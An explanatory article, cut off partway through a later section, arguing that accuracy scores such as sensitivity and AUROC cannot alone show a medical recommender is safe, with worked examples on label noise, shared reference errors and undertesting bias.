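# Why accuracy scores cannot by themselves show that a medical recommender is safe

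## What a medical recommender is and what its scores measure

A medical recommender is software that proposes a diagnosis, a test or a treatment for an individual patient. Some recommenders only advise and leave the decision to a clinician, while others act on their own output. Most contain a model, a mathematical rule that a computer has derived from past cases. Developers usually report the model's performance as a score, such as the share of sick patients it detects. A high score does not prove that the software is safe, although readers easily take it as proof.

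Medical recommenders differ in what they do. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, contrasts radiology software with an automated insulin delivery system. The radiology software predicts whether and where a scan shows evidence of cancer. In the insulin system, a model predicts the user's blood glucose from sensor readings, carbohydrates eaten and planned exercise, and another function of the device turns that prediction into a dose. IMDRF suggests that evaluators of the radiology software may concentrate on whether its output is accurate and clinically useful, but that evaluators of the insulin system may need to look more broadly, at whether patients' outcomes improve.

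The insulin system also shows how a score can fail to reflect what matters to the patient. A common score for numerical forecasts is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual values. A glucose forecast that is 60 units too high adds as much error as one that is 60 units too low. But a forecast that is too high can lead the device to give too much insulin, which can make the user lose consciousness, while one that is too low may only leave their blood sugar raised for some hours.

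### From patient records to a test score

Developers build a model from the records of past patients. Each case needs inputs, such as a scan or blood results, and a label, which is the recorded answer, such as "malignant" or "had sepsis". The reference standard is the procedure that produces the labels used for scoring. It may be a pathologist's examination of tissue, the verdict of a panel of experts, or a billing code entered by the hospital. Their accuracy varies, but the computer treats every label as correct.

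The developers then divide the cases into training, tuning and test data. An algorithm uses the training data to adjust the model's internal numbers, shrinking the gap between its outputs and the labels. The developers use the tuning data to compare versions of the model and choose settings. They keep the test data apart until the end, because a model can do well on cases it was trained on by reproducing their labels. The score summarizes how the finished model's outputs compare with the labels in the test data.

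ADNEX is a well-documented example of a medical recommender. It estimates before surgery how likely a woman's ovarian tumour is to be malignant, which helps surgeons choose between an advanced and a conservative operation. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX to compare 32 performance measures. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients who joined their studies between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested the model on 894 women who joined between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour.

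Many other recommenders depend on electronic health records, which clinicians keep for patient care rather than for testing software. IMDRF warns that these records can reflect what a patient could afford or preferred, so they may not represent care elsewhere. In *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Safety Outcomes*, a review of 53 studies, Choudhury and Asan (2020) point out that people with limited access to care may have fewer tests and less information in their records, and that institutions record patient information in different ways.

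### The basic measures

Suppose a recommender assesses 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have a certain disease, and flags those it classes as sick. Suppose too that every label is correct. The results are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sick | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Healthy | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that the recommender flags, here 950 of 1,000, or 95%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients that it does not flag, here 8,550 of 9,000, also 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are sick, here 950 of 1,400, or 68%, so nearly one in three flagged patients is healthy.

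A clinician looking at a flag does not yet know whether the patient is sick. For this reason Van Calster and colleagues regard predictive values as more clinically relevant than sensitivity and specificity, which start from the true answer and work backwards. Positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

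If only 100 of the 10,000 patients were sick, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 95 true flags and 495 false ones. The positive predictive value would drop to 16%, even though the recommender had not changed.

Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the recommender classes correctly, can be even more misleading. It is 95% in the example, but a useless program that flagged nobody would reach 90%. If only 100 patients were sick, that program would reach 99% and score higher than the real recommender. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a review of how to evaluate diagnostic AI, finds that many studies still rely on a single summary measure and limited testing on past data.

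Many models give a risk between 0% and 100% instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a patient is flagged. For ADNEX a common choice is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a woman with cancer. At this threshold ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and missed 20, and it also flagged 164 of the 460 benign ones. Its sensitivity was therefore 95% and its specificity 64%. The positive predictive value was 72%, higher than in the example of 10,000 patients, because almost half of these women had cancer. A higher threshold would spare more women an unnecessary operation but miss more cancers.

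The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on any one threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The ADNEX test data contain 434 × 460 = 199,640 pairs of one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour. The model's AUROC was 0.91, so it put about 91% of those pairs in the right order.

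The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Calibration measures whether the predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it assigns a 20% risk turn out to have the disease. ADNEX's predicted risks were too low overall. They add up to roughly 353 cancers, but the women had 434.

Van Calster and colleagues show that a model can rank patients well even when its risks are very badly calibrated. They imagine dividing every ADNEX risk by 100. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.91, but no risk can exceed 1%. No woman would reach the 10% threshold, and all 434 cancers would go unflagged.

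They conclude that no AUROC value makes a model useful, and that even good calibration as well does not show that a model should guide surgery. That decision also requires judging how bad a false positive is compared with a missed case. The oncology review *Beyond AUC* similarly warns that a model with a high AUROC, poor calibration and no net benefit over existing strategies is not ready for clinical use.

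### What safety means

In medical device risk management, safety means freedom from unacceptable risk. The governing standard, the International Organization for Standardization's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (ISO 14971:2019), defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm includes any injury or damage to people's health. The standard applies to software, and later ISO guidance on machine learning leaves its requirements unchanged.

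ISO requires each manufacturer to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not set the level itself, and it accepts that some risk remains in any clinical procedure. Calling a device safe is therefore partly a judgement about how much risk its benefits justify, and a test set contains no information about that.

Most of the 50 sick patients whom the recommender missed may come to little harm if they have a slow-growing skin cancer and their doctor will examine them again in three months. If they have sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill quickly, and the nurses have stopped checking patients without a flag, some may die. The sensitivity would be 95% in both cases. The harm from the 450 false flags is just as hard to judge from the table, since a false flag might lead to a blood test or an operation.

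According to IMDRF, whether a measured performance is good enough depends partly on how serious the condition is, whether an earlier screening or a later confirmation can catch errors, and whether an intervention follows automatically from the output. Repeated use can also increase the chance of a false flag. In the example, a healthy patient has a 5% chance of a false flag at each assessment. If the recommender assessed that patient every day for ten days, and each day's error were independent of the others, the probability of at least one false flag would be about 40%.

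### A model on a dataset and a system in use

Sensitivity, AUROC and the other measures describe how a model performs on a dataset, whereas safety depends on the whole system in use, including the people who read the output, their other work and the treatment that follows. IMDRF similarly distinguishes external validation of a model, which tests whether its performance carries over to new data, from clinical evaluation, which covers the entire device with its intended user and workflow.

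*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) describes software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to a likely cardiac arrest. The Danish company Corti trained it on labelled past calls. Human operators miss around a quarter of the cardiac arrests that happen outside hospital, and each minute of delay before defibrillation lowers the chance of survival by 10%. In a study of old Danish calls, the software had a significantly higher AUROC than the operators and recognised arrests faster. A Swedish study confirmed the result.

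A Danish trial then gave the alerts to operators during live calls. The software alone again recognised cardiac arrest better than the operators did, but operators who received its alerts did not improve significantly. The trial did not investigate why. Sujan and colleagues, two of whom work for Corti, suggest that the software may have raised so many false alarms that operators lost confidence in it, or that these operators may already have been too good to improve much. The lack of a statistically significant improvement does not prove that the alerts were useless, but the software's good score had not brought a clear gain for the service. The trial also measured how well and how quickly operators recognised an arrest, which does not show whether the patient lived.

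There is little evidence of how medical AI devices affect patients. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration were linked to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The other devices could still be safe, but few people have checked directly.

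Even research on patient safety can present performance scores as safety outcomes. Choudhury and Asan set out to exclude studies that reported only an algorithm's performance, yet the "patient safety outcomes" they list include an AUROC above 0.87 for telling real changes in vital signs from artefacts. Another study they reviewed came closer to measuring the effect on patients. It found that clinicians changed their orders after 43% of a system's medication alerts, but this does not show whether patients came to less harm as a result.

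### From a score to a judgement of safety

An accuracy score measures how well a model's outputs agree with the recorded labels in one dataset. Safety concerns harm to patients when people use the system, so a score is evidence for safety but does not establish it.

Accuracy scores can be strong evidence, especially when the scores are poor. If a sepsis recommender missed half of all cases and clinicians meant to rely on it alone, its sensitivity would be reason enough to reject it. A good score removes that objection but not others. How much more evidence a device needs depends on the stakes, and IMDRF allows for a range of methods, from sound retrospective studies to prospective studies in the setting where people will use the device. When a retrospective score is enough, that is because of what people already know about the disease, the workflow and the consequences of an error.

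Between the score and a conclusion about safety lie several steps, and any of them can fail while the original score stays the same:

1. The labels must be correct, or their errors must be of a kind that analysts can measure and allow for.
2. The labels must record the patient's condition, and not just what clinicians suspected or did about it.
3. If the recommender proposes treatments, the records must show accurately when each measurement and treatment took place. Otherwise off-policy evaluation, which estimates from past records how patients would have fared under a treatment rule that nobody followed, can go wrong.
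4. If the recommender is a language model that gives medical advice, success on test questions must carry over to conversations with real users.
5. The performance must hold for patients in other hospitals and later years.
6. Once the system is in operation, monitoring must reveal failures early enough for someone to act.
7. Patients must fare better with the system than they would without it.
8. The benefits must justify the risks that remain, which is a matter for hazard analysis and for a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

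## How wrong labels distort the model and its score

A label can be wrong because the disease is hard to recognise, a tired reader missed it, software misread a report or someone typed the wrong code. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 60 papers on label noise, the disagreement between recorded labels and the truth. Studies of how often expert readers disagree with one another, or with their own earlier readings, found rates from 5% to 40%, depending on the specialty and dataset.

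Wrong labels can distort a model during training and its score during testing, and the two effects can differ greatly in size. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records and Its Impact on Machine Learning* compares hospital records of gestational diabetes, which begins in pregnancy, with validated diagnoses. The records lacked 564 of the 3,952 true cases (14%), and 771 of the 4,159 cases they did list (18.5%) were absent from the validated data. Correcting the labels in the training data hardly changed the model, but correcting those in the test data raised its average precision, which summarises how many of the highest-ranked patients are sick. Even a perfect model would have had a sensitivity of only 81% against the uncorrected records, because nearly a fifth of the women recorded as having the disease did not have it.

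### Apparent sensitivity and specificity

The reference standard has its own sensitivity and specificity. The recommender in the earlier example assesses 10,000 patients, 1,000 of them sick, with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95%. If the labels are also 95% sensitive and 95% specific, 950 of the sick patients and 450 of the 9,000 healthy ones have a positive label. Only 5% of all labels are wrong, but 32% of the positive labels are wrong (450 of 1,400).

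Developers who trust these labels calculate sensitivity as the share of patients with a positive label whom the recommender flags. As *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* explains, the apparent true positives then include both sick people whom the test and the reference standard classified correctly and healthy people whom both classified incorrectly. The size of each group depends on whether the test and the reference standard tend to be wrong about the same patients.

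Suppose first that the recommender's errors are independent of the label errors, so it is no more likely to err where the label is wrong. The results below are averages, so some counts include half a patient.

| Patient's true state and label | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sick, positive label | 902.5 | 47.5 | 950 |
| Healthy, positive label | 22.5 | 427.5 | 450 |
| Sick, negative label | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
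| Healthy, negative label | 427.5 | 8,122.5 | 8,550 |

The recommender flags 925 of the 1,400 patients with a positive label, so its apparent sensitivity is 66%. It leaves 8,125 of the 8,600 patients with a negative label unflagged, so its apparent specificity is 94.5%. Most of the loss in sensitivity comes from the 427.5 healthy patients whom the recommender correctly left unflagged but who count as missed cases because they were wrongly labeled positive.

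In general, let p be the prevalence, Se and Sp the recommender's true sensitivity and specificity, and SeL and SpL those of the labels. With independent errors:

apparent sensitivity = [p × Se × SeL + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × (1 − SpL)] ÷ [p × SeL + (1 − p) × (1 − SpL)]

apparent specificity = [(1 − p) × Sp × SpL + p × (1 − Se) × (1 − SeL)] ÷ [(1 − p) × SpL + p × (1 − SeL)]

The denominator is the share of patients labelled positive for sensitivity and the share labelled negative for specificity. In each numerator, the first product covers patients for whom the recommender and the label are both right, and the second covers patients for whom both are wrong. The formulas also show why wrong labels distort the results most for rare diseases. If half of the patients were sick, the same recommender and labels would give an apparent sensitivity and specificity of 90.5% each.

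### When the recommender shares the labels' mistakes

Now suppose that the recommender reproduces every label, including the wrong ones. It flags the 950 sick and 450 healthy patients who have a positive label. Its apparent sensitivity and specificity are both 100%, but the true values are still 95%, and it still misses 50 sick patients.

The opposite extreme is a recommender that errs only on patients whose labels are right. If its true sensitivity and specificity are also 95%, its apparent sensitivity is 64% and its apparent specificity is 94%. So equally good recommenders can have an apparent sensitivity anywhere from 64% to 100%, and it is close to 64% when their errors are independent of the label errors.

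Shared errors can inflate a recommender's score even if it doesn't reproduce every error in the labels. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the reference standard detects only half of the sick patients but never raises a false alarm. If a new test has a true sensitivity of 80% and its errors are independent of the reference standard's, its apparent sensitivity is also 80%. If the results of the two tests have a correlation of 0.4 among sick patients, the new test's apparent sensitivity rises to 96%.

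*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes the same pattern more generally. Errors in the reference commonly lower accuracy scores when they are independent of the classifier's errors, and raise them when the two are strongly correlated. The paper also warns that independence often cannot be assumed when the classifier and the reference rely on the same phenomenon. This is usually the case in medical imaging, where the software and the reader who labels its test cases often look at the same image.

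### What happens to the AUROC

The AUROC compares pairs of patients, so wrong labels affect it by putting the wrong patients into the pairs. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, derived how much:

observed AUROC = (1 − α − β) × true AUROC + (α + β) ÷ 2

Here α is the share of positive labels that are wrong, and β is the share of negative labels that are wrong. These differ from the error rates of the reference standard, which are calculated separately for patients who truly have the condition and those who don't. In the example, α is 450 of 1,400, or 0.321, and β is 50 of 8,600, or 0.006.

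The formula comes from pairing patients labelled positive with patients labelled negative. In about 67.5% of these pairs, both labels are correct, and the model ranks the sick patient higher with probability equal to its true AUROC. In another 32.4%, both patients are sick or both are healthy, and the model is equally likely to rank either one higher. In the remaining 0.2%, the patient labelled positive is healthy and the one labelled negative is sick. Combining the three cases, a true AUROC of 0.95 becomes an observed one of about 0.80, and even a perfect model would reach only 0.84.

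The derivation assumes that labelling errors occur at random among the sick and at random among the healthy, so that a faint tumour is no more likely to be mislabelled than an obvious one. It also assumes that α and β add up to less than 1, because otherwise the labels would be uninformative or reversed. When both assumptions hold, the formula is reassuring for anyone who only wants to compare models. Observed AUROC rises linearly with true AUROC, so the model with the higher true AUROC also has the higher observed one, apart from chance variation in the sample.

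Real label errors are rarely random, since readers miss small and unusual lesions more often. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows that under many kinds of case-dependent noise, patients with a higher true risk still have a higher probability of a positive label. A model trained to rank patients by the noisy labels can therefore still learn a good ranking. But the formula still does not apply, and a comparison between models can mislead when one of them has learned the reference's mistakes. A model that reproduced the labels in the example would have an observed AUROC of 1, compared with 0.84 for the perfect model.

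### Labels written by language models

Paying experts to relabel hospitals' millions of scans is expensive, so many developers use software, increasingly a large language model, to extract labels from the reports radiologists wrote at the time. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, studied how such labels affect the scores of diagnostic models. They mention a version of GPT-4 that agreed with experts on 95–98% of cancer findings in CT reports, so labels about as good as those in the example are realistic.

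They simulated 10,000 cases with a disease prevalence of 10%, 30%, 70% or 90%, and gave them labels whose sensitivity and specificity ranged from 90% to 100% in steps of one percentage point. They then scored diagnostic models of known quality against these labels. For each combination, they calculated the best and worst scores that the overlap between the model's errors and the label errors could produce, and they ran 5,000 random trials in which the errors were independent.

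At 10% prevalence, a perfect model's apparent sensitivity fell to about 53% when the labels found every true case but had a specificity of 90%. Among 10,000 patients, such labels mark 900 healthy patients as positive along with the 1,000 sick ones. (The abstract pairs the 53% with a specificity of 95%, but the results section has 90%, and the formula gives 69% at 95%.) Similarly, at 90% prevalence, labels with a sensitivity of 90% lowered a perfect model's apparent specificity to about 53%.

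At 10% prevalence, the apparent sensitivity of a model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95% could vary by 37 percentage points when the labels had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. When label specificity fell below 95%, even the best possible apparent sensitivity was below the model's true 95%. Raising label specificity from 90% to 100% narrowed the uncertainty in apparent sensitivity by as much as 24%, compared with 6% for the same gain in label sensitivity. Chavoshi and colleagues therefore advise developers to write prompts that avoid false positives when the finding is rare and false negatives when it is common.

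The study concludes that label noise systematically lowers scores, but this depends on the label errors in its trials being independent of the diagnostic model's errors, which it lists as a limitation. Independence is plausible for a diagnostic model trained elsewhere on biopsy results, because there is no reason to expect a language model to misread "possible pneumonia" in the reports of the same patients whose scans the diagnostic model misreads. It is much less plausible if the developers used the same language model to label their training data.

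### Labels read from the same image

ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, was an early warning about wrong labels. Software extracted its labels from radiology reports, and Wei and colleagues describe the dataset as widely known to be noisy. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) checks the labels against the images. Models trained on the collection can learn its labeling flaws and still do well in testing, because the test labels have the same flaws.

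A review of dental software shows how large the gap might be. Apical periodontitis is an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root that destroys bone and can show on an X-ray as a dark patch. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examined the reference standards used in 44 studies of AI that detects the disease. In 33 studies, the labels came from people reading the same image that the model received. Only eight used a reference independent of the image, and two of those recorded the outcome of later treatment, which tests prognosis, not detection. Two studies used a mixed reference, and in the remaining one the source of the labels could not be determined. Eleven of the 44 models worked on three-dimensional scans from cone-beam computed tomography (CBCT), and none of these had an independent reference.

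This matters because dental X-rays do not show the disease reliably. In human cadavers, where researchers could examine the tissue itself, readers of a single digital X-ray found 27% of the diseased roots, and readers of CBCT scans found 89%. Small lesions and those deep in the spongy bone are the most likely to be invisible on an X-ray. A reader who labels an X-ray with an invisible lesion will tend to record "healthy", and so will a model trained on that reader's labels.

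Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate what a reported sensitivity would mean if a model knew about the disease only through such labels:

true sensitivity = reported sensitivity × SeL + (1 − reported specificity) × (1 − SeL)

A model with a reported sensitivity of 90% and a reported specificity of 98% would have a true sensitivity of about 26% if the labels found 27% of the disease. It would have a true sensitivity of about 50% if they found 55%, as X-rays of living patients did when judged against CBCT. The distortion is far larger than in the example of 10,000 patients because the labels are far worse.

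These are scenarios, not corrections. A model might pick up traces of disease that readers overlook, and one study found differences in image texture where CBCT showed a lesion and the X-ray reader saw none. Such a model would be better than the calculation suggests, and perhaps better than its own score. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether a model does this, because the labels don't record the lesions that the reader missed.

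Studies have tested one commercial product line against both kinds of reference. Its sensitivity was 92.3% in a study of 60 teeth, where two people labelled the teeth by reading the same X-rays. Its sensitivity was 47.9% in a study of 339 teeth, where two specialists labelled the teeth from CBCT scans without seeing the software's output. Clinicians working from the X-rays in that second study reached 65.3%. The studies also differed in size, patients and conditions, so the choice of reference may explain only part of the difference.

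The review did not screen the literature twice or register a protocol, and it presents its proportions as describing only these 44 studies, not the whole field. Its evidence from human tissue comes from only two series of cadavers. But its main finding is a count, which others can check because the sentence behind each classification is published. The review also found that the reporting guidelines for such studies require researchers to describe the reference standard, but not to say whether it was independent of the image. A study can therefore meet every requirement and still measure only how well software agrees with a reader.

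A positive label can also be correct about the image but wrong about the disease. A dark patch at the root of a tooth may be a tumour or cyst unrelated to an infected root canal. Such lesions made up 5.6% of one large series and 42.4% of a series of surgical biopsies from patients whom dentists had selected for surgery. A model that detects dark patches perfectly would still recommend the wrong treatment for some patients with these lesions.

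### What wrong labels do in training

Training adjusts a model to fit the labels of many similar patients. If a few of those labels are wrong at random, the correct ones outweigh them, and the model can end up more accurate than the labels it learned from. But when the same kind of patient always gets the wrong label, there are no correct labels to offset the error, and the model learns it.

Studies disagree on how much label noise a model can tolerate. Most of those that Wei and colleagues reviewed found that noisy labels substantially harmed performance, while some argued that deep learning resists them well. *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology* reports that models classifying tissue images could compensate for up to 10% of wrong labels when there were two classes, and up to 20% in tasks with more classes or several labels per image. This result and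 the negligible effect of cleaning the training labels in the gestational diabetes study suggest that models can often tolerate moderate noise in training labels, but not that the same labels are good enough for testing.

Wrong labels distort predicted risks more easily than rankings. In the example, a patient whose true risk of disease is r has a probability of 0.05 + 0.9 × r of getting a positive label. A model trained on those labels will learn that probability instead of the true risk. It will assign 5.9% to a patient whose true risk is 1%, and its predictions will add up to 1,400 cases among patients of whom 1,000 are sick. Menon and colleagues prove that this kind of noise leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. But a surgeon who operates above a predicted risk of 10% would be operating above a true risk of 5.6%. If the test labels contain the same noise, the model will appear perfectly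 calibrated.

There are many methods for training on noisy labels, and Wei and colleagues recommend starting with simple ones: a scoring rule that limits the influence of cases the model keeps getting wrong, lower weights for suspicious cases, or a training order that begins with easy cases. All of them need some way to tell a wrong label from a difficult patient. The two can be hard to distinguish automatically, because a model also tends to keep getting rare forms of a disease wrong.

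### Which patients receive the mistakes

Even if one of these methods works and the model is accurate on average, a clinician still has to decide about one patient. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise* that training on noisy labels leaves patients in a "lottery of mistakes", because knowing exactly how often the labels are wrong does not reveal which ones are.

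Nagaraj and colleagues define regret as a mismatch between how a prediction is judged against the recorded label and how it is judged against the truth. If a woman has cancer but is recorded as not having it, a prediction of "no cancer" looks correct but is wrong, while a prediction of "cancer" looks wrong but is correct. Regret therefore arises whenever the label is wrong, whatever the model predicts. They prove that the expected regret for a patient equals the probability that the patient's label is wrong, given everything in the record, so a better training method cannot reduce it.

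They tested this on five clinical datasets, including data on shock, lung cancer and deaths in intensive care. They treated the original labels as true and changed 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive ones to negative. They then trained models either by ignoring the noise or by using an established method that adjusts the training for the known rate of label errors. With 40% of the positive labels changed in the mortality data, the adjustment lowered a simple model's true error rate from 33.2% to 19.4%, nearly the rate achieved with little noise, but the regret was 19.5% with either method.

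A small share of wrong labels can make many patients' labels doubtful. The experiment changed only positive labels, so any negative label could be a changed positive. Even when only 5% of the positives had been changed, more than half of the patients in each dataset had a label that might be wrong. In the example of 10,000 patients, only 500 labels are wrong, but each of the 1,400 positive labels has a 32% chance of being wrong.

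Even with clean labels, an imperfect model makes mistakes on patients whom nobody can identify in advance. But developers could then look back at past cases, see which patients the model had failed, and perhaps find out what they had in common. With noisy labels, the model's apparent errors are a mixture of real failures and wrong labels, so it could be failing mostly on young women without the developers being able to tell.

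To partly remedy wrong labels, Nagaraj and colleagues generate many versions of what the clean labels might have been, train a model on each and measure how often these models are wrong about each patient. Developers can then drop the most doubtful cases from training, or the system can withhold its most doubtful predictions and leave those patients to a clinician. In one dataset on shock with 20% label noise, withholding 40% of predictions this way lowered the error rate among the rest by 6.6% compared with using the model's own confidence to choose which to withhold. However, the method relies on an assumption about how the label errors arise, and gives false reassurance if that assumption is wrong.

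### Cleaning the labels

Developers who doubt their labels can have better readers relabel the images. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* describes tests on thousands of X-rays whose labels a panel of radiologists had agreed on. Four other radiologists read the same images separately, so the researchers could compare both people and software against the panel. Such a panel removes the errors of report-reading software and most lapses by individual doctors. But the method works only if the image contains enough information for careful readers to find the disease.

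Having several people read each image reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If three readers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. If all three miss the same faint lesions, the vote misses them too. Agreement between readers therefore measures consistency, not accuracy, although low agreement is a clear warning. Two specialists who separately read 1,717 dental X-rays disagreed on 22% of the teeth, according to Alkhattab and Bokhary. In 27 of their 44 studies, they found no measure of agreement or any other figure for judging the labels.

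A vote also discards how strongly the readers agreed, since six out of ten and ten out of ten both produce the label "positive". *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the share of positive votes as a probability and scoring models against that. Its version of the AUROC takes every pair of patients and adds up the probabilities that the one with the higher score is positive and the other negative. It then divides by the sum of the probabilities that exactly one of the two is positive. When every label is certain, this is the ordinary AUROC.

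Lionetti and colleagues compared four image-recognition networks on skin lesions and chest X-rays. Scores based on probabilistic labels were mostly lower and closer together than scores based on majority votes, and on several tasks a different network came first. Rankings were also more stable when the researchers resampled the annotations. Probabilistic labels therefore correct the false certainty of a majority vote, and that certainty can affect which product a hospital buys. But they work only if the share of votes is a fair estimate of the probability of disease. If all ten readers overlook a lesion, the estimated probability is zero and the score is as wrong as it would be with a majority vote. The researchers add that the clinical consequences of choosing models this way are still unknown.

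Reading every case again is often too expensive. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2021) suggests ranking the cases so that experts spend their time on those that most need a new label. This makes sense for training data, but test data needs care because experts may be tempted to recheck only the cases where the model and the label disagree. If the recommender in the example copies every label, they would have nothing to recheck, and the score would stay at 100%.

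### Correcting the score

Statisticians can also leave the labels alone and correct the result. If they know the prevalence and the accuracy of the labels, the formulas for apparent sensitivity and specificity give two equations with two unknowns, the recommender's true sensitivity and specificity. Solving them with the apparent values of 66% and 94.5% gives 95% for both. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* (Omurtag and Fenton, 2012) extends the method to tests that people have to interpret, using the agreement between readers to estimate how often the readers err.

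The estimate from Omurtag and Fenton's method is only as reliable as the accuracy figures assumed for the reference. They applied the method to recordings of brain activity from emergency patients in Brooklyn. Specialists had read each recording twice, once with the patient's medical information, which served as the reference, and once without it. The specificity of the reading without it was 64% if the reference was perfect, but 81% if the reference had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and which figure was right could not be determined from the recordings alone.

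The formulas also assume that the recommender's errors are independent of the errors in the labels. This assumption is more dangerous because the scores may not reveal when it is false. Suppose that a recommender reproduces half of the wrong labels in the example, so that it flags 225 of the 450 healthy patients with a positive label and misses 25 of the 50 sick patients with a negative label. Among the correctly labeled patients, it flags 700 of the 950 who are sick and 450 of the 8,550 who are healthy. Its true sensitivity is 72.5% and its true specificity is 92.5%. But it has flagged 925 of the 1,400 patients with a positive label and 475 of the 8,600 with a negative one, exactly as the better recommender did. The two therefore have identical apparent scores, and the correction returns 95% for both recommenders.

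*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several correction methods on simulated data and found that all of them performed poorly when the errors of the test and the reference depended on each other. Latent class models instead treat the true disease status as unknown and estimate it from the pattern of agreement among several tests, none of which has to be perfect. These models can allow for shared errors, but the analyst has to choose how the tests depend on one another. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* finds that this choice affects the result.

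Better evidence requires information that the model did not use. One option that Alkhattab and Bokhary list is to give only some patients a better test, such as a CBCT scan, and use statistics to extend the result to the rest. The researchers must choose these patients by a known rule, such as drawing at random from each combination of flag and label. This works whether the errors are independent or shared, because the better test reveals the shared errors directly.

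Checking negative patients with a better test requires a large sample if the disease is rare. In the example, 8,125 patients have a negative label and no flag from the model, so the label and the model both missed any who are sick. If researchers test 200 of these patients and find one who is sick, that patient represents about 41 sick patients in the whole group. Finding one more or one fewer can therefore shift the estimated sensitivity by several percentage points. It may also be unethical to give a biopsy or extra radiation to people who seem healthy. The better test makes errors too, and CBCT still missed about a tenth of the diseased roots in the cadavers.

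Where no better test is possible, Alkhattab and Bokhary recommend calculating how the result would change under different degrees of shared error, or claiming only that the software agrees with expert readers. That claim may be enough for software meant to save readers time, but not for software meant to find disease that readers miss. Neither a second reader nor a correction formula will help if the label accurately records something other than the disease, such as a doctor's decision to order a test.

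## Labels that record what clinicians did

Health records reflect what clinicians did as well as what illnesses patients had. They include a test result only if someone ordered the test, and the time recorded for a diagnosis is often when someone acted on it. Researchers who turn these records into labels can therefore mistake an untested patient for a healthy one, or the start of treatment for the start of illness.

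*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) cites an early warning about such labels, a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues. The study found that equating patients' need for care with its cost led to inequities in care. Someone who cannot reach or afford a doctor may be very ill and still have low medical costs. A model trained on costs can therefore rank that person below an equally ill patient who gets treatment, even if the cost data are accurate. Chang and colleagues suspected that diagnostic tests could bias models in a similar way.

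### When untested patients count as healthy

Suppose researchers want a model to recognise an infection that a laboratory test can confirm. They label patients by their test results, but most patients never had the test. Researchers often label these patients negative, because a model trained only on tested patients might work only for the small fraction whom clinicians already test. Many sepsis models rely on definitions that require laboratory tests, so every untested patient is negative by definition.

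Chang and colleagues use the term disparate censorship for a difference in testing rates between groups of patients, which may be justified if one group has less disease. Undertesting is a difference in testing between patients who have the same risk. If P(test | r, A) is the probability that a patient in group A with risk r gets a test, clinicians undertest group B relative to group A when P(test | r, A) is higher than P(test | r, B) over some range of risks. Equal overall testing rates do not rule out undertesting, because a group with more disease should get more tests. Chang and colleagues' examples of unequal testing include lower rates of colon cancer screening among Black patients and biases in the cardiac evaluation of women.

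Suppose two groups each have 5,000 patients, of whom 500 are sick, and the test is always right. Clinicians test 450 of the sick patients in group A but only 250 of those in group B, perhaps because the disease causes less familiar symptoms in group B. If untested patients are labelled negative, group A has 50 false negative labels and group B has 250.

A model trained on these labels can learn to classify people with the less familiar symptoms as healthy. Suppose it flags 90% of sick patients whom clinicians tested, 10% of sick patients they did not test, and 5% of healthy patients.

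| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sick patients with a positive label | 450 | 250 |
| Of these, flagged | 405 | 225 |
| Sick patients with a negative label | 50 | 250 |
| Of these, flagged | 5 | 25 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| True sensitivity | 82% | 50% |

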